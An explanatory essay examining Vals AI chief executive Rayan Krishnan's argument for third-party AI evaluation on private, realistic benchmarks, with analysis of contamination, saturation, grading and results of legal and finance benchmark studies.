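# Rayan Krishnan's case for independent evaluation of AI models

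## Who Rayan Krishnan is and what he argues

Rayan Krishnan is the co-founder and chief executive of Vals AI, a San Francisco company that tests how well AI models, and products built on them, do professional work in fields such as law, finance and software. AI developers usually publish test scores with their models, but Krishnan argues that these scores are not enough to judge a model by. He thinks an organisation that neither builds nor sells the model should test it on realistic tasks and keep the questions private.

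Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on the subject, also distrusts the tests. He considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, as Huo reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), though doubts remain about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Krishnan sells the kind of evaluation he recommends, so it helps to distinguish his own claims from his company's advertising and his investors' enthusiasm.

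### How a model gets a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. In CorpFin, one of the first benchmarks Vals AI built, the tester gives a language model a commercial credit agreement (the contract that sets the terms of a business loan) and asks questions about it. The model has to find the relevant clauses and reason from them. Its score is the percentage of its answers that a grading rule marks as correct. In April 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score, 64.8%, according to *Benchmarks for Industry*, a 2024 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

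Right-or-wrong marking works for multiple choice and short factual answers, but a legal memo needs a rubric, a list of criteria for grading an open-ended answer. In an October 2025 legal research study, Vals AI asked whether each response was substantially correct, supported by citations and easy to understand, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Either a person or a second language model can apply the rubric. Using a model is cheaper, but it makes the score depend partly on the judging model.

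The score also depends on the harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and settings a tester uses to run the model. The same model can score quite differently if one harness lets it search a document, run code and try again after an error, while another allows only a single attempt from memory. Vals AI says in an unsigned account of its methods that it runs every model through its own fixed harness, so that differences in scores come from the models rather than the harness.

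Then there is chance. Vals AI publishes a standard error beside each score. For a test that it runs once on n questions, with marks x₁ to xₙ and an average mark x̄, the formula is

SE = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

If a model scores 55% on 200 right-or-wrong questions, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a rival that scores 57% may be no better. Vals AI notes that this figure leaves out variation from changing the prompt or the settings. It also can't be used to detect a leaked test, because a leak makes the score wrong even when the standard error is small.

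This kind of leak is called contamination, which means that a model's training data contains test questions, answers or close copies of them. Contamination can raise the model's score without improving its ability. Saturation occurs when the leading models score so close to the maximum that a benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. A private, or held-out, test set consists of questions that the tester withholds from the public and from model developers.

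A self-reported score is one that a system's developer or seller produced and published itself, often in a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, tests and limits. In a third-party evaluation, an organisation that neither builds nor sells the system tests it. Task realism is how closely a test task matches the work, materials and standards of the job it represents. A test can be third-party without being realistic, or the reverse, and Krishnan wants tests that are both.

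### From Stanford to Vals AI

Krishnan and his co-founder, Langston Nashold, both studied computer science at Stanford University. They dropped out of a master's programme focused on AI to start the company, according to tech360.tv's *Startup Aims to Revolutionise AI Testing with Independent Evaluation System* (2024), which summarises an interview they gave to Bloomberg. QA Financial's *Industry on a mission*, published the same spring, says they completed the degree. The dropout account is better sourced because it comes from the Bloomberg interview.

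Sources also give different dates for the company's founding. Sacra's *Vals AI*, a business profile, gives 2024, while Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores*, which draws on an interview with Krishnan, gives August 2023. The earlier date is more likely right. Vals AI launched on 11 April 2024, after a small preview earlier that year, so the founders had evidently been at work for some time. Sacra's date is probably the year of the public launch.

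At launch the company ranked 15 models on four benchmarks. Three were its own (CorpFin, ContractLaw and TaxEval), and the fourth, LegalBench, was an existing open test of legal reasoning. The results gave some early support to the idea that one general score is a poor guide for a buyer. GPT-4 led Anthropic's smaller Claude 3 Sonnet by only 3.4 points on corporate finance (64.8% against 61.4%) but by 17.4 on tax (54.5% against 37.1%). A firm choosing between the two for loan documents might reasonably have taken the smaller model if it was cheaper, but that would have been a mistake for tax work, at least if TaxEval was a fair sample of such work.

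### The case as Krishnan has made it, 2024 to 2026

In the 2024 launch interview, as summarised by tech360.tv, Krishnan stressed that nobody yet knew whether the models suited real-world use, at a time when hospitals and law firms were starting to deploy them. He compared a model to a well-educated person who still needs training to become an expert in a field. The summary also includes a concern that models had already been exposed to benchmark questions online, but it is unclear whether Krishnan raised it. Nashold was more critical, telling QA Financial that benchmarks were "currently self-reported", with "a concerning amount of dataset cherry-picking", and that developers often trained on test questions by accident.

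Later in 2024, Vals AI announced a study of legal AI products, which became the first Vals Legal AI Report (VLAIR). Krishnan said in LegalTechTalk's *Vals AI, the LLM evaluator, Announces a Market-First Legal AI Benchmarking Study* that the company had tested AI models on their own on standard legal analysis and would now apply its methods "under more real-world conditions". The report came out on 27 February 2025 and compared the products with a lawyer baseline, the score of human lawyers on the same tasks.

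That day, Krishnan criticized another third-party evaluation, a 2024 study by Stanford researchers which suggested that legal AI tools hallucinate (produce false statements or sources) more than 17% of the time. He told Legal IT Insider that the study had left many law firms "very confused" and was holding back adoption, and that Vals AI had set out to overcome its "core problems". His team collected questions from ten leading US and UK law firms about how they wanted to use the products. It also got the vendors' permission and full access, and included human lawyers for comparison. (The article also describes the Stanford questions as contrived and designed to trick the tools, but those are the journalist's words, not a quotation from Krishnan.) So by 2025 he no longer considered independence sufficient, because an outside tester could still ask the wrong questions or fail to set up the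 product properly.

Krishnan was fairly measured about the results. In a statement that LexBlog printed, and that Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* quoted in part, he said that not all the tools were equal and that the study's standards would help people understand the technology's impact and, above all, its limitations. He told Legal IT Insider that writing a one-paragraph summary was like multiplying two three-digit numbers, something a person would now hand to a machine. But he would not want his own lawyer to use such a tool "out of the box" for redlining, or marking up changes to a contract. He expected law firms to start asking for some minimum of outside checks before even trying a product.

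Krishnan made his fullest case on 13 August 2026, when Vals AI announced a large round of venture funding. Krishnan (2026), in *Series A*, begins with "hill-climbing", a term from optimisation, where a program searches for a high point by taking one upward step after another. He uses it for the way AI researchers make progress: they define something measurable, find where the model falls short, improve it and measure again. He credits this method with every major advance in the field. But he argues that good tests are running out, because developers improve models faster than anyone can build new ones. He says investors have put trillions into making intelligence and comparatively little into measuring it.

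Others in the field see the same bottleneck. Lambert (2026) wrote in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that "hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard," and that people underrate how hard independent evaluation is.

Krishnan also complains that the companies that build the models often produce or run the new benchmarks. A company that produces a benchmark decides what counts as ability and can choose, knowingly or not, tasks that its model already does well. Even if someone else wrote the questions, the company running the benchmark picks the harness, the number of attempts and the result to publish. To address this second problem, Vals AI takes some public benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench, and runs every model on them itself under the same settings.

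### The argument in numbered premises

The case below is pieced together from these statements. Some of it comes from Krishnan himself, some appears only on unsigned company pages, and one important part comes only from his investors.

1. Public tests leak into training data. Krishnan writes this in his own name in the 2026 post. The company's unsigned account of its methods adds an indirect route: test questions can reach a new model through synthetic data, meaning training text that another model generated.

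2. Models soon saturate the tests. This is Krishnan's as well, since he writes that models "summit old benchmarks in months". He speaks of old benchmarks in general. The emphasis on academic ones belongs to his investors at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Investing in Vals*.

3. Exam scores predict professional work poorly. Krishnan comes close to this without putting it so flatly. He voiced doubt about real-world use in 2024, built the 2025 study on law firms' own questions, and describes his benchmarks as measuring the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors. The contrast with "contrived exam-style benchmarks" is from the unsigned account. The outright claim, that a model can look brilliant on a leaderboard and still struggle with messy work in many steps, is from Li and colleagues.

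4. Sellers have reasons to present themselves well. Only the investors state the motive. Li and colleagues write that sellers know more than buyers and have "every incentive to present themselves favorably". Krishnan's post reports that developers produce and run their own tests and leaves it there. The unsigned account repeats much of the post nearly word for word, then accuses the developers of cherry-picking examples and tuning their evaluations to score well.

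5. Therefore buyers, governments and the developers themselves need an outside evaluator with private, realistic tests. Krishnan names all three groups in his own name. He also compares AI with finance and healthcare, markets that in his account have independent institutions to do the measuring.

As chief executive, Krishnan presumably approves what the company's website says about its rivals, so the missing signatures shouldn't be given too much weight. It still matters to the argument which premises are signed, because the signed and unsigned premises support different parts of the conclusion.

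Leaks are a reason to keep questions private, poor prediction is a reason to make them realistic, and saturation is only a reason to keep writing harder ones. Privacy does not prevent saturation. Vals AI kept CorpFin's questions private, but Li and colleagues report that it still replaced the test in May 2026 because the test no longer separated the models well enough. None of these problems requires an outside evaluator. Google or OpenAI could write fresh, realistic questions, keep them private and grade its own models on them. The premise about sellers rules that out, but Krishnan leaves that premise to other people.

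He may not need it, because his post contains another argument for the same conclusion. He writes that AI laboratories "lack a credible way to demonstrate continued model progress". Even if a developer is honest and keeps an excellent private test, its score proves little to a customer, who cannot see the questions or repeat the run. An honest developer therefore has its own reason to want an examiner whom other people believe. This argument accuses nobody, and it seems the better of the two. The same problem applies to Vals AI, since customers cannot see its private questions either.

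Buyers could also test models themselves on their own documents, which would make the tests private and realistic. The company's early argument against this was about cost. In *Vals AI*, its profile on the recruitment site Wellfound, it called manual review of model outputs by a hired team "prohibitively expensive and slow". That may be true for a small law firm, but it is less obviously true for a large bank, and automated grading lowers the price for everyone. For governments, Krishnan's own wording weakens his conclusion. He writes that they "must develop their own expertise" to measure advanced models, which sounds more like a case for a public laboratory than for a contract with a private one. But he adds that Vals AI has supported the US Department of Commerce and members of Congress, so perhaps he sees outside evaluators as helping governments build that expertise.

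The conclusion also calls for private benchmarks and independent testing together, though an independent tester can use public questions, as Vals AI does with SWE-bench. *Benchmarks for Industry* notes that the public can scrutinise open tests and every developer can use them. It also acknowledges that developers can cherry-pick among open tests and that the questions may end up in training data, and it calls independent testing on private benchmarks "one way" to deal with both problems.

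## Contamination, saturation and private test sets

People often conflate two faults of public tests, contamination and saturation. Li and colleagues, for instance, complain in a single sentence that public datasets saturate and leak. Contamination inflates a model's score, so the score overstates the model's ability. When a test is saturated, its scores are still accurate but uninformative, because all the leading models score about the same.

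### What a leak does to a score

Suppose a model can really solve 60% of the questions on a test, but a fifth of the test has leaked into its training data, and it answers 95% of those questions correctly. Its score is

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%

A competing model that has never seen the questions and solves 64% of them comes second. In general, if a share c of the test has leaked, and a model would solve a share p of the questions without the leak but gets a share q of the leaked ones right, the leak adds c(q − p) to its score, which is 7 points here. Weak models gain most, since the same leak would add 13 points for a model that would otherwise solve 30% of the questions, but only 1 point for one that would otherwise solve 90%.

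Test questions most simply get into training data when someone posts a test online and a developer collects the page along with the rest of the web. They can also get in through synthetic data, when a model memorises a question and reproduces it in the text it generates. Developers can also tune towards a known test without training on its questions, by keeping whichever version of a model scores best on it. This isn't strictly contamination, but it inflates the score in much the same way. A model that can search the web may also look up the answer during the test. Vals AI complains in *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* that BrowseComp, a public test of web search, rewards memorised knowledge and leaked answers more than searching.

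Researchers have measured the effect by contaminating models on purpose. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports the results of giving extra training to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. After training on 15,000 clean examples, the model averaged 42.47% on six maths and science benchmarks. With 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six benchmarks, a smaller total, it averaged 53.27%. With 1.2 million clean examples, it averaged 61.18%. Adding the tests to the training data therefore produced more than half the improvement that came from using eighty times as much clean data. Contamination raised the score on the 2025 AIME, a maths competition, from 21.67% to 40%, but the score on the 2023 AMC, an easier one, stayed at 77.5%.

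Those were exact copies, which a careful developer can filter out. Near copies are harder to catch. For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), researchers searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose data is open to inspection, for questions that ask the same thing as a test question in different words. They found many, despite the Olmo team's strong efforts to remove duplicates. They then trained models on such rewordings. Accuracy on MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, rose by up to 22 percentage points, while a control benchmark stayed flat. Training on a realistic number of rewordings also raised scores on held-out questions from the same benchmark. The models had apparently learned how to do that particular test. (With programming the gains did carry over from one benchmark, MBPP, to another, HumanEval, so some of what the models learned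 there was more general.)

Two studies suggest that contamination can raise scores only so far. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers trained dozens of very small models on data that held between 0 and 3,162 copies of a maths test. Scores rose sharply only at around 100 copies, though larger models benefited more from any given number of copies. In *Gaperon* (2025), researchers deliberately mixed benchmark questions into the last stage of training a French-English model. The model could match the scores of the best models but not drastically exceed them. A leak is therefore unlikely to make a poor model look perfect, but it can easily add a few points, and buyers often choose between models that are only a few points apart.

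Outsiders can rarely tell whether a model was trained on the test questions, because they cannot see its training data. Only 9 of 30 models came with a report of how much their training data overlaps with the tests, according to *Position*, a paper that urges developers to provide such reports.

### When true scores stop helping

Models can saturate a benchmark much faster than expected. Benjamin Todd, a writer who was more bullish about AI than most, predicted that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September, as Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, a recorded discussion, one speaker says that most benchmarks now saturate within months and that very good ones might last a year or two.

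According to Vals AI's *Updates* (2025), no model did well enough in August 2025 to win a medal in the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for high-school students. By October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had both achieved a perfect score on the company's version of the contest. Both scores may be legitimate, but a buyer can't use them to tell which model is the better programmer. LegalBench has nearly the same problem. Its top three models scored between 88.30% and 88.56% in October 2026, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*.

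Wrong answer keys make this worse, especially for models near the top of the scale. Suppose 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, so that a model is marked down for answering those questions correctly. A model that can solve half the questions fails 52.5% of the test, and the wrong answers in the key cause less than a tenth of those failures. A model that can solve 98% fails 6.9%, and the key causes nearly three quarters of those failures, so improving the model further would hardly change its score. A model that hasn't seen the answer key should not score much above 95% on such a test, so a score of 98% would be a reason to suspect that the model had memorised the key, including its wrong answers.

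A test can also saturate well below 100%. On its *CorpFin* page, Vals AI describes its benchmark of questions about credit agreements as saturated, although the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored only 73.19%. The top five models were within 2.3 points of each other, and a score of 73% on 858 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Li and colleagues date CorpFin's replacement to May 2026, but the update log on Vals AI's *Vals Index* page gives 13 August. The log is more likely right; the test that left the index in May was CaseLaw.

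Vals AI replaced CorpFin with its *Excel Modeling Benchmark*, which tests whether a model can build a working financial spreadsheet. Inkling Small, a small model from Thinking Machines, had scored 69.62% on CorpFin, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 66.71%. On the new benchmark, Inkling Small scored 31.76% and Opus 4.8 scored 69.37%. The two tests measure different skills, so CorpFin's scores may have been accurate for reading contracts, but they did not reveal a very large difference between these models.

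CorpFin scores may have stalled at around 73% because the highest score anyone could reasonably get was far below 100%. Some of the questions asked for opinions, such as whether a contract had any unusual terms for adjusting earnings, and experts may disagree about those. A language model also marked the answers and may have made mistakes. Only someone with access to the hidden questions could check whether these problems limited the scores.

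The Vals Index, which combines the company's results in finance, coding, law and tax, has a similar top score but more room to measure progress. On 25 November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led with 70.06%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 69.45% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon with 69.23%. Inkling Small came last of 43 models with 26.62%. The index weights each sector by its share of the US economy:

Index ≈ 0.52 × finance score + 0.37 × coding score + 0.08 × legal score + 0.03 × tax score

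Finance and coding therefore make up almost 90% of the total, so Fable 5.2 can lead despite scoring only 5.0% on one of the two legal tests, where Gemini 4 Argon scores 27.1%. Less than a point separates the top three models, so the index is better evidence of which models belong in the leading group than of which one is best.

The company keeps the index useful by replacing the tests in it. In August 2025 it released a second version of CaseLaw, a private test of legal reasoning, because models were saturating the first. It dropped the second version less than nine months later for the same reason. Public tests seem to become saturated in much the same way. Artificial Analysis (2026), another evaluator, removed GPQA Diamond, a public science test, from its own index in September 2026.

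### Vals AI's three sets of questions

Keeping a test secret prevents leaks, and *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that it also makes it harder for developers to tune a model towards the test. However, only the test's owners can then see what it contains.

Vals AI tries to reduce that drawback by dividing most of its own benchmarks into three sets. The public validation set shows people what the questions are like. Companies can license a larger private validation set to test their own systems. Vals AI keeps the test set private and publishes scores only from that set. For CorpFin, the public set had 20 questions about one credit agreement, the private validation set had 340 questions about 17 agreements, and the test set had 858 questions about 43.

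The licensed set is useful to a customer only if results on it predict results on the hidden one. Vals AI says it provides "statistical evidence" that the two are correlated, which is an improvement on its earlier promise of "(statistical) proof". But scores on almost any two tests of reading contracts will be highly correlated if the sample runs from very weak models to very strong ones. A customer also needs to know whether models of similar ability rank the same way on both sets, since those are the hard ones to choose between. The score levels need to match too, because one set could be ten points easier throughout without changing the correlation. And the correlation needs to be measured recently, because one measured before customers trained on the licensed set is weak evidence about their models afterwards.

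Vals AI gives no such figures on its CorpFin page, but it has published similar ones for the Vals Index. The index uses only part of Code Migration, a test in which models translate software into other programming languages. When the company chose that part, scores on it differed from scores on the full test by 0.8 points on average, or 1.1 points for models it had not used in making the choice. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the models and equals 1 when the orders are identical, was 0.99, and no model moved by more than three ranks. The agreement is good, though a change of three ranks could still matter among the leaders. Good agreement is also easier to achieve here than between two separate sets, because the full test includes every question in the shorter one.

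Li and colleagues add that Vals AI limits the number of runs on its private sets, though they don't give the limit. This protects against a developer learning from its scores without seeing the questions. Suppose a developer submitted 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 60% on an 858-question test, and published only the best result. If luck affected each version separately, the best would score about 63% by chance alone. In practice the gain would be smaller, since versions of the same model tend to fail on the same questions. Limiting runs also reduces the chances for the questions to leak.

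### Problems with hidden questions

The most obvious objection is that outsiders cannot check hidden questions for errors. Vals AI responds by having experts write the questions and showing the public a sample, but a sample of 20 can easily miss faults. If 5% of CorpFin's questions were faulty, a random sample of that size would have a 36% chance of containing none of them. A customer with all 340 licensed questions would almost certainly find some, so customers are best placed to check the company's work.

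Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks* reports that the company fixed impossible or ambiguous checks in Vibe Code Bench, where models build web applications, and adopted a stricter rule for passing. When Vals AI regraded the existing applications from 51 models, scores fell and the middle of the ranking shifted. Artificial Analysis (2026) also revised erroneous questions in one of its tests, so this is an ordinary problem in the field. Vals AI deserves credit for publishing the correction, but anyone who had relied on the old middle rankings was relying partly on faults in the grading.

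Private questions can also be exposed on a developer's own servers, because an evaluator has to send them there to test a model the developer won't hand over. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that contracts and rules against logging have long kept such questions confidential at Google. That may well be true, but outsiders have to take Google's word for it. Their pilot relied on cryptography instead. It placed a Gemini Flash Lite model and an evaluator's questions in a sealed computing environment, so that Google could not see the questions and the evaluator could not see the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. If this works for larger models, it would largely answer the objection.

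Vals AI does not discuss server logs in its account of its methods. CorpFin's final table has 134 entries, so the company must have sent out its hidden questions many times. A developer who logged them would still have to work out the answers, which are not sent with the questions, so the repeated testing is not enough to conclude that the questions leaked.

The licensed questions carry a different risk, because customers can train on them. Vals AI offered CorpFin's 340 licensed questions to companies to "evaluate and improve" their own models. The test questions come from a separate set, so a model can't memorise their answers this way. But the MuSR experiment suggests that training on close relatives of a test can raise the score without much general improvement. A model trained on the licensed questions might get better at reading credit agreements, or it might only learn what these experts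 tend to ask. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* recommends a control, which here would be a second set of credit-agreement questions written by other people. If only the CorpFin score went up, the improvement would probably be shallow. Vals AI could also look for models that do much better on the licensed set than on the hidden one.

Keeping a test private doesn't require an outside evaluator either, and some companies that sell AI already do it. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, wrote the private benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, and Artificial Analysis gives that benchmark 15% of the weight in its index. Private or held-out material now accounts for 60% of the index.

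### Whether rankings survive inflated scores

Leaks would matter less if models were still ranked correctly when their scores were too high. Moritz Hardt, who calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" according to Quanta Magazine, has studied why they drive progress despite their faults. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says part of the reason is that rankings hold up much better than scores. The evidence comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that researchers deliberately made different. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on ImageNot, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracies generally don't carry over between datasets, even similar ones.

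In the earlier example, if both models had seen the same fifth of the test and answered 95% of those questions correctly, the weaker one would score 67% and the stronger one 70.2%. Both scores would be too high, but the order would be right. The order was wrong only because just one model had seen the questions. In the ImageNot experiment, every design learned from the same pictures, but the developers of language models use different and mostly secret training data. There is little reason to expect all their models to have seen the same test questions.

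Vals AI's 2025 results offer some evidence that models rank differently on public and private benchmarks. One version of Claude Opus 4.1 made the top ten on five of nine public benchmarks but on none of the private ones, which Vals AI took as a sign that the field needed more private tests. Contamination could explain this, but so could subject matter, since many of the public tests were academic and the private ones covered law, tax and finance. Grok 4, from xAI, did poorly on Vals AI's private legal and tax tests, yet within days Vals AI reported strong results for it on other private benchmarks. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to compare public and private questions of the same subject and difficulty.

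Even a correct ranking doesn't show buyers how often a model is right. A bank deciding whether its analysts should check every figure needs to know if the model is right 60% or 90% of the time.

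## Testing professional work instead of exam questions

A figure like that helps the bank only if the test questions resemble its analysts' work. Krishnan starts with the people who do the work. He told Legal IT Insider that the law firms' questions in the first VLAIR study defined "the use cases and the entire data set". Li and colleagues, who are his investors, write that Vals AI tests whether a model can do legal research rather than whether it can pass the bar exam.

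Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. A written exam on road signs may be a valid test of knowing the signs, but it is a poor test of driving. A test can lack validity because it leaves out part of the job, or because it rewards something that isn't part of the job, such as writing at length. Taking questions from real work makes a tester less likely to leave out something important, but it does much less to stop the marking from rewarding the wrong thing.

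Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, support Krishnan's general point. They argue that fixed benchmarks are a poor guide to how AI performs in use, and that evaluators should test specific tasks instead of vague targets like "general intelligence". They also want evaluators to monitor systems after release. They cite a finding that fewer than 6% of evaluations up to December 2023 considered how people and AI interact.

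### The Stanford study

The Stanford researchers whose 2024 study Krishnan criticised were also trying to test legal work. According to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), they wrote more than 200 open-ended questions and registered them in advance, which kept them from choosing questions to suit the results. Some questions concerned legal doctrine, past rulings or the bar exam, while others depended on a particular place or date, asked for simple facts, or contained a false assumption about the law. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI gave incorrect information more than 17% of the time, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research more than 34% of the time. The researchers also counted an answer as a hallucination if it described the law correctly but cited a source that didn't support it.

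Legal IT Insider's charge that the questions were contrived to trick the tools is mostly wrong. Only one of the four question types contained a false assumption, and the tools generally handled those questions well, so they can't explain much of the error rate. But the researchers did aim for difficult questions, the kind "where legal research may be needed the most", so a firm shouldn't take 17% as the error rate for its everyday work. Krishnan therefore had good reason to ask firms for their own questions.

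He was also right to want a comparison with human lawyers. The researchers found that the legal tools made fewer errors than GPT-4, but a 17% error rate is hard to judge without knowing how often lawyers would get the same questions wrong. His complaint about permission is weaker. The vendors gave researchers no systematic access and published no test results of their own, so waiting for permission might have meant no study.

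### Seven tasks from law firms

For its own study, published in February 2025, Vals AI collected questions, model answers and marking criteria from law firms. (Krishnan spoke of ten firms, but the acknowledgements list eight, half of them anonymous.) The questions covered seven tasks, and the published results cover four products: Harvey Assistant, Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel, vLex's Vincent AI and Vecflow's Oliver. Each vendor chose which tasks to enter. For the lawyer baseline, the legal services company Cognia Law found "average" independent lawyers and gave them two weeks to answer the same questions, which the lawyers believed were ordinary client work.

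| Task | Lawyers | Best AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Document Q&A | 70.1% | 94.8% (Harvey) |
| Summarisation | 50.3% | 77.2% (CoCounsel) |
| Transcript analysis | 53.7% | 77.8% (Harvey) |
| Data extraction | 71.1% | 75.1% (Harvey) |
| Chronologies | 80.2% | 80.2% (Harvey) |
| Redlining | 79.7% | 59.4% (Harvey) |
| EDGAR research | 70.1% | 55.2% (Oliver) |

Vals AI also gives Harvey's redlining score as 65.0% in one place. The lower figure is probably right, since it equals 41 of the task's 69 checks, and no whole number of checks gives 65.0%.

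A language model marked the answers blind. For each check, it received the firm's reference answer and one thing a correct response had to contain, and it returned a pass or a fail. Vals AI estimated a person would have needed more than 400 hours for the same work. The company then reviewed the fails a second time, but it doesn't mention reviewing the passes. If it reviewed only the fails, its corrections could only raise scores.

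The lawyers lost on document Q&A largely because they wrote short answers. One question was whether a client could terminate a contract for breach. The lawyers correctly answered yes but, unlike every AI product, left out the cure period, the time allowed for the other side to fix the breach. That omission could hurt a client, so deducting marks for it seems fair. But the lawyers didn't know who would read the answer or why, and in practice they could have asked. The gap of 24.7 points therefore partly reflects how much detail people and AI products give by default.

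The set-up also affected the result that went most clearly the other way, in the task that used EDGAR, the US securities regulator's database of company filings. The lawyers could search EDGAR directly and use Google, whereas the products received only the question, without the filters a customer might set. Some products may not have had access to every type of filing. One question asked for the last day on which investors could sell their holdings in a BlackRock fund on the NYSE Arca exchange. The lawyers found the right filing, and Oliver returned nothing. Oliver was the only product left in this task, so its score of 55.2% is weak evidence about legal AI in general.

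Krishnan said he wouldn't want his own lawyer to rely on a redlining tool as it comes, and the scores fit that caution. In one test, someone had added a single clause to a licence agreement. The lawyers found it easily, but Harvey also flagged many changes that nobody had made, and Vincent AI asked for the original document. But Vals AI tested the two vendors' general assistants because the questions didn't suit their dedicated redlining features, so the scores are weak evidence about those features. Krishnan himself had stressed the need to test products as their makers intended.

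### Who chose the questions

In an interview included in *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, Artificial Lawyer asked Krishnan about the risk of an "empirical fallacy", meaning that testers find a result because they are looking for it. The question was fair, since he said in the same interview that he hoped for more adoption of legal AI. Krishnan replied that the benchmark questions came from law firms and represented real needs, so they didn't especially favour the vendors. Tara Waters, who led the project, added that the firms had chosen what interested them most and hadn't designed the questions for AI tools.

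This is a good answer to the suspicion that Vals AI picked easy questions. But client confidentiality prevented the firms from handing over past work, so they wrote questions and answers for the study, using documents that weren't confidential. The tasks that were easiest to share may also have been easier for AI. The chronology task, for example, used one document per question, while a lawyer in a real dispute may have to piece events together from a large collection. Vals AI also considered a task on e-discovery, the search for evidence in large sets of documents, but dropped it for lack of data.

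### Legal research in October 2025

The February study left out legal research, the subject of the Stanford study, because Vals AI wanted to test it separately. The company's *VLAIR* report of October 2025 gives the results for three specialised products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Stanford had tested none of these, so the results couldn't show whether its findings about the tools it had tested still held.

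The study used 200 questions about US law, one of which Vals AI later discarded because of an error. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who had written them, and at least two people marked each one. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, authoritativeness (the quality of the cited sources) 40%, and appropriateness (whether a lawyer could send the answer on without rewriting it) 10%.

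The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT matched the three legal products' average of 80% for accuracy but scored six points below them for authoritativeness. Krishnan told Artificial Lawyer that general models had become much better at using the web and avoiding hallucinations, and that the gap in sources might narrow too.

Under these weights, a wrong answer that cited the right authorities and read well could score 50%, while a correct and readable answer with no citations would score 60%. Most law firm partners would surely see a bigger difference between the two, especially if they were about to advise a client.

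Scores also differed widely between questions. The lawyers scored 100% on a California question about a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed broker, while some AI products treated it as a real estate question and missed the securities law that applied. The lawyers scored only 18% on a question about whether the Federal Trade Commission has power over non-profit organisations, because they gave the general rule without properly explaining its exceptions. All the AI products scored at least 80% on that question.

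### When a gap may be noise

The four AI products in the October study were within about four points of one another, which may not be enough to rank them. When every question is either right or wrong, Vals AI's formula for the standard error reduces to approximately

SE = √[p(1 − p) / n]

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. With 200 questions and 80% correct, this is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. If two products' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(2.8² + 2.8²), or about 4 points. Two equally good products would then differ by at least four points about a third of the time. The October study allowed part marks, which usually vary less than right-or-wrong marks, so its standard errors were probably somewhat smaller.

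A paired comparison can be more precise, because the products answered the same questions. Let b be the number of questions that only the first product got right, and c the number that only the second got right. Then

SE of the difference = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

Suppose the products score 82% and 78% on 200 questions. If the first got 10 questions right that the second missed, and the second got 2 right that the first missed, the standard error of the difference is 1.7 points, so the four-point gap is probably real. If those counts are 24 and 16, the standard error is 3.1 points, and chance could easily explain the gap. A buyer needs the results for each question to tell these cases apart.

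Harvey's lead over the lawyers on document Q&A is unlikely to be luck, even under a stricter calculation than the one Vals AI used. The company based its error bars on 77 separate checks, but those checks came from only 30 questions, and the AI products usually passed either all or none of the checks on a question. Using 30 as the sample size instead gives standard errors of about 4 points for Harvey and 8 for the lawyers, and the gap between them is still more than two and a half times its own standard error.

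### Newer tests of law and finance

Vendors have had more than a year to improve the products tested in the two VLAIR studies. Vals AI's newest legal results, updated on 5 November 2026, come from its *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI models on their own. Krishnan co-wrote the accompanying paper. Each model can search case law and the web, read what it finds and work for up to three hours on a question.

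Practising lawyers write the questions and a rubric for each one. The rubrics have about nine required items on average, and an answer counts as correct only if it satisfies every item, because a partly correct legal answer can sound convincing while omitting something critical. This avoids the problem with the October weights, but it makes high scores much harder to reach. If a model satisfied each of ten items 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would get only about 60% of the questions right.

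Gemini 4 Carbon led with 55.77%, just one of the 208 private questions ahead of three models tied for second at 55.29%. But it cost $8.74 per test, compared with $0.59 for Muse Spark 1.3 Max, one of those three. Models did worst on questions that required them to reconcile conflicting authorities, passing 20.7% of these on average, compared with 28.4% of all questions.

The best models score about 88% on the public LegalBench test but 56% on a more realistic test. The second test is also marked more strictly, which probably explains much of the drop.

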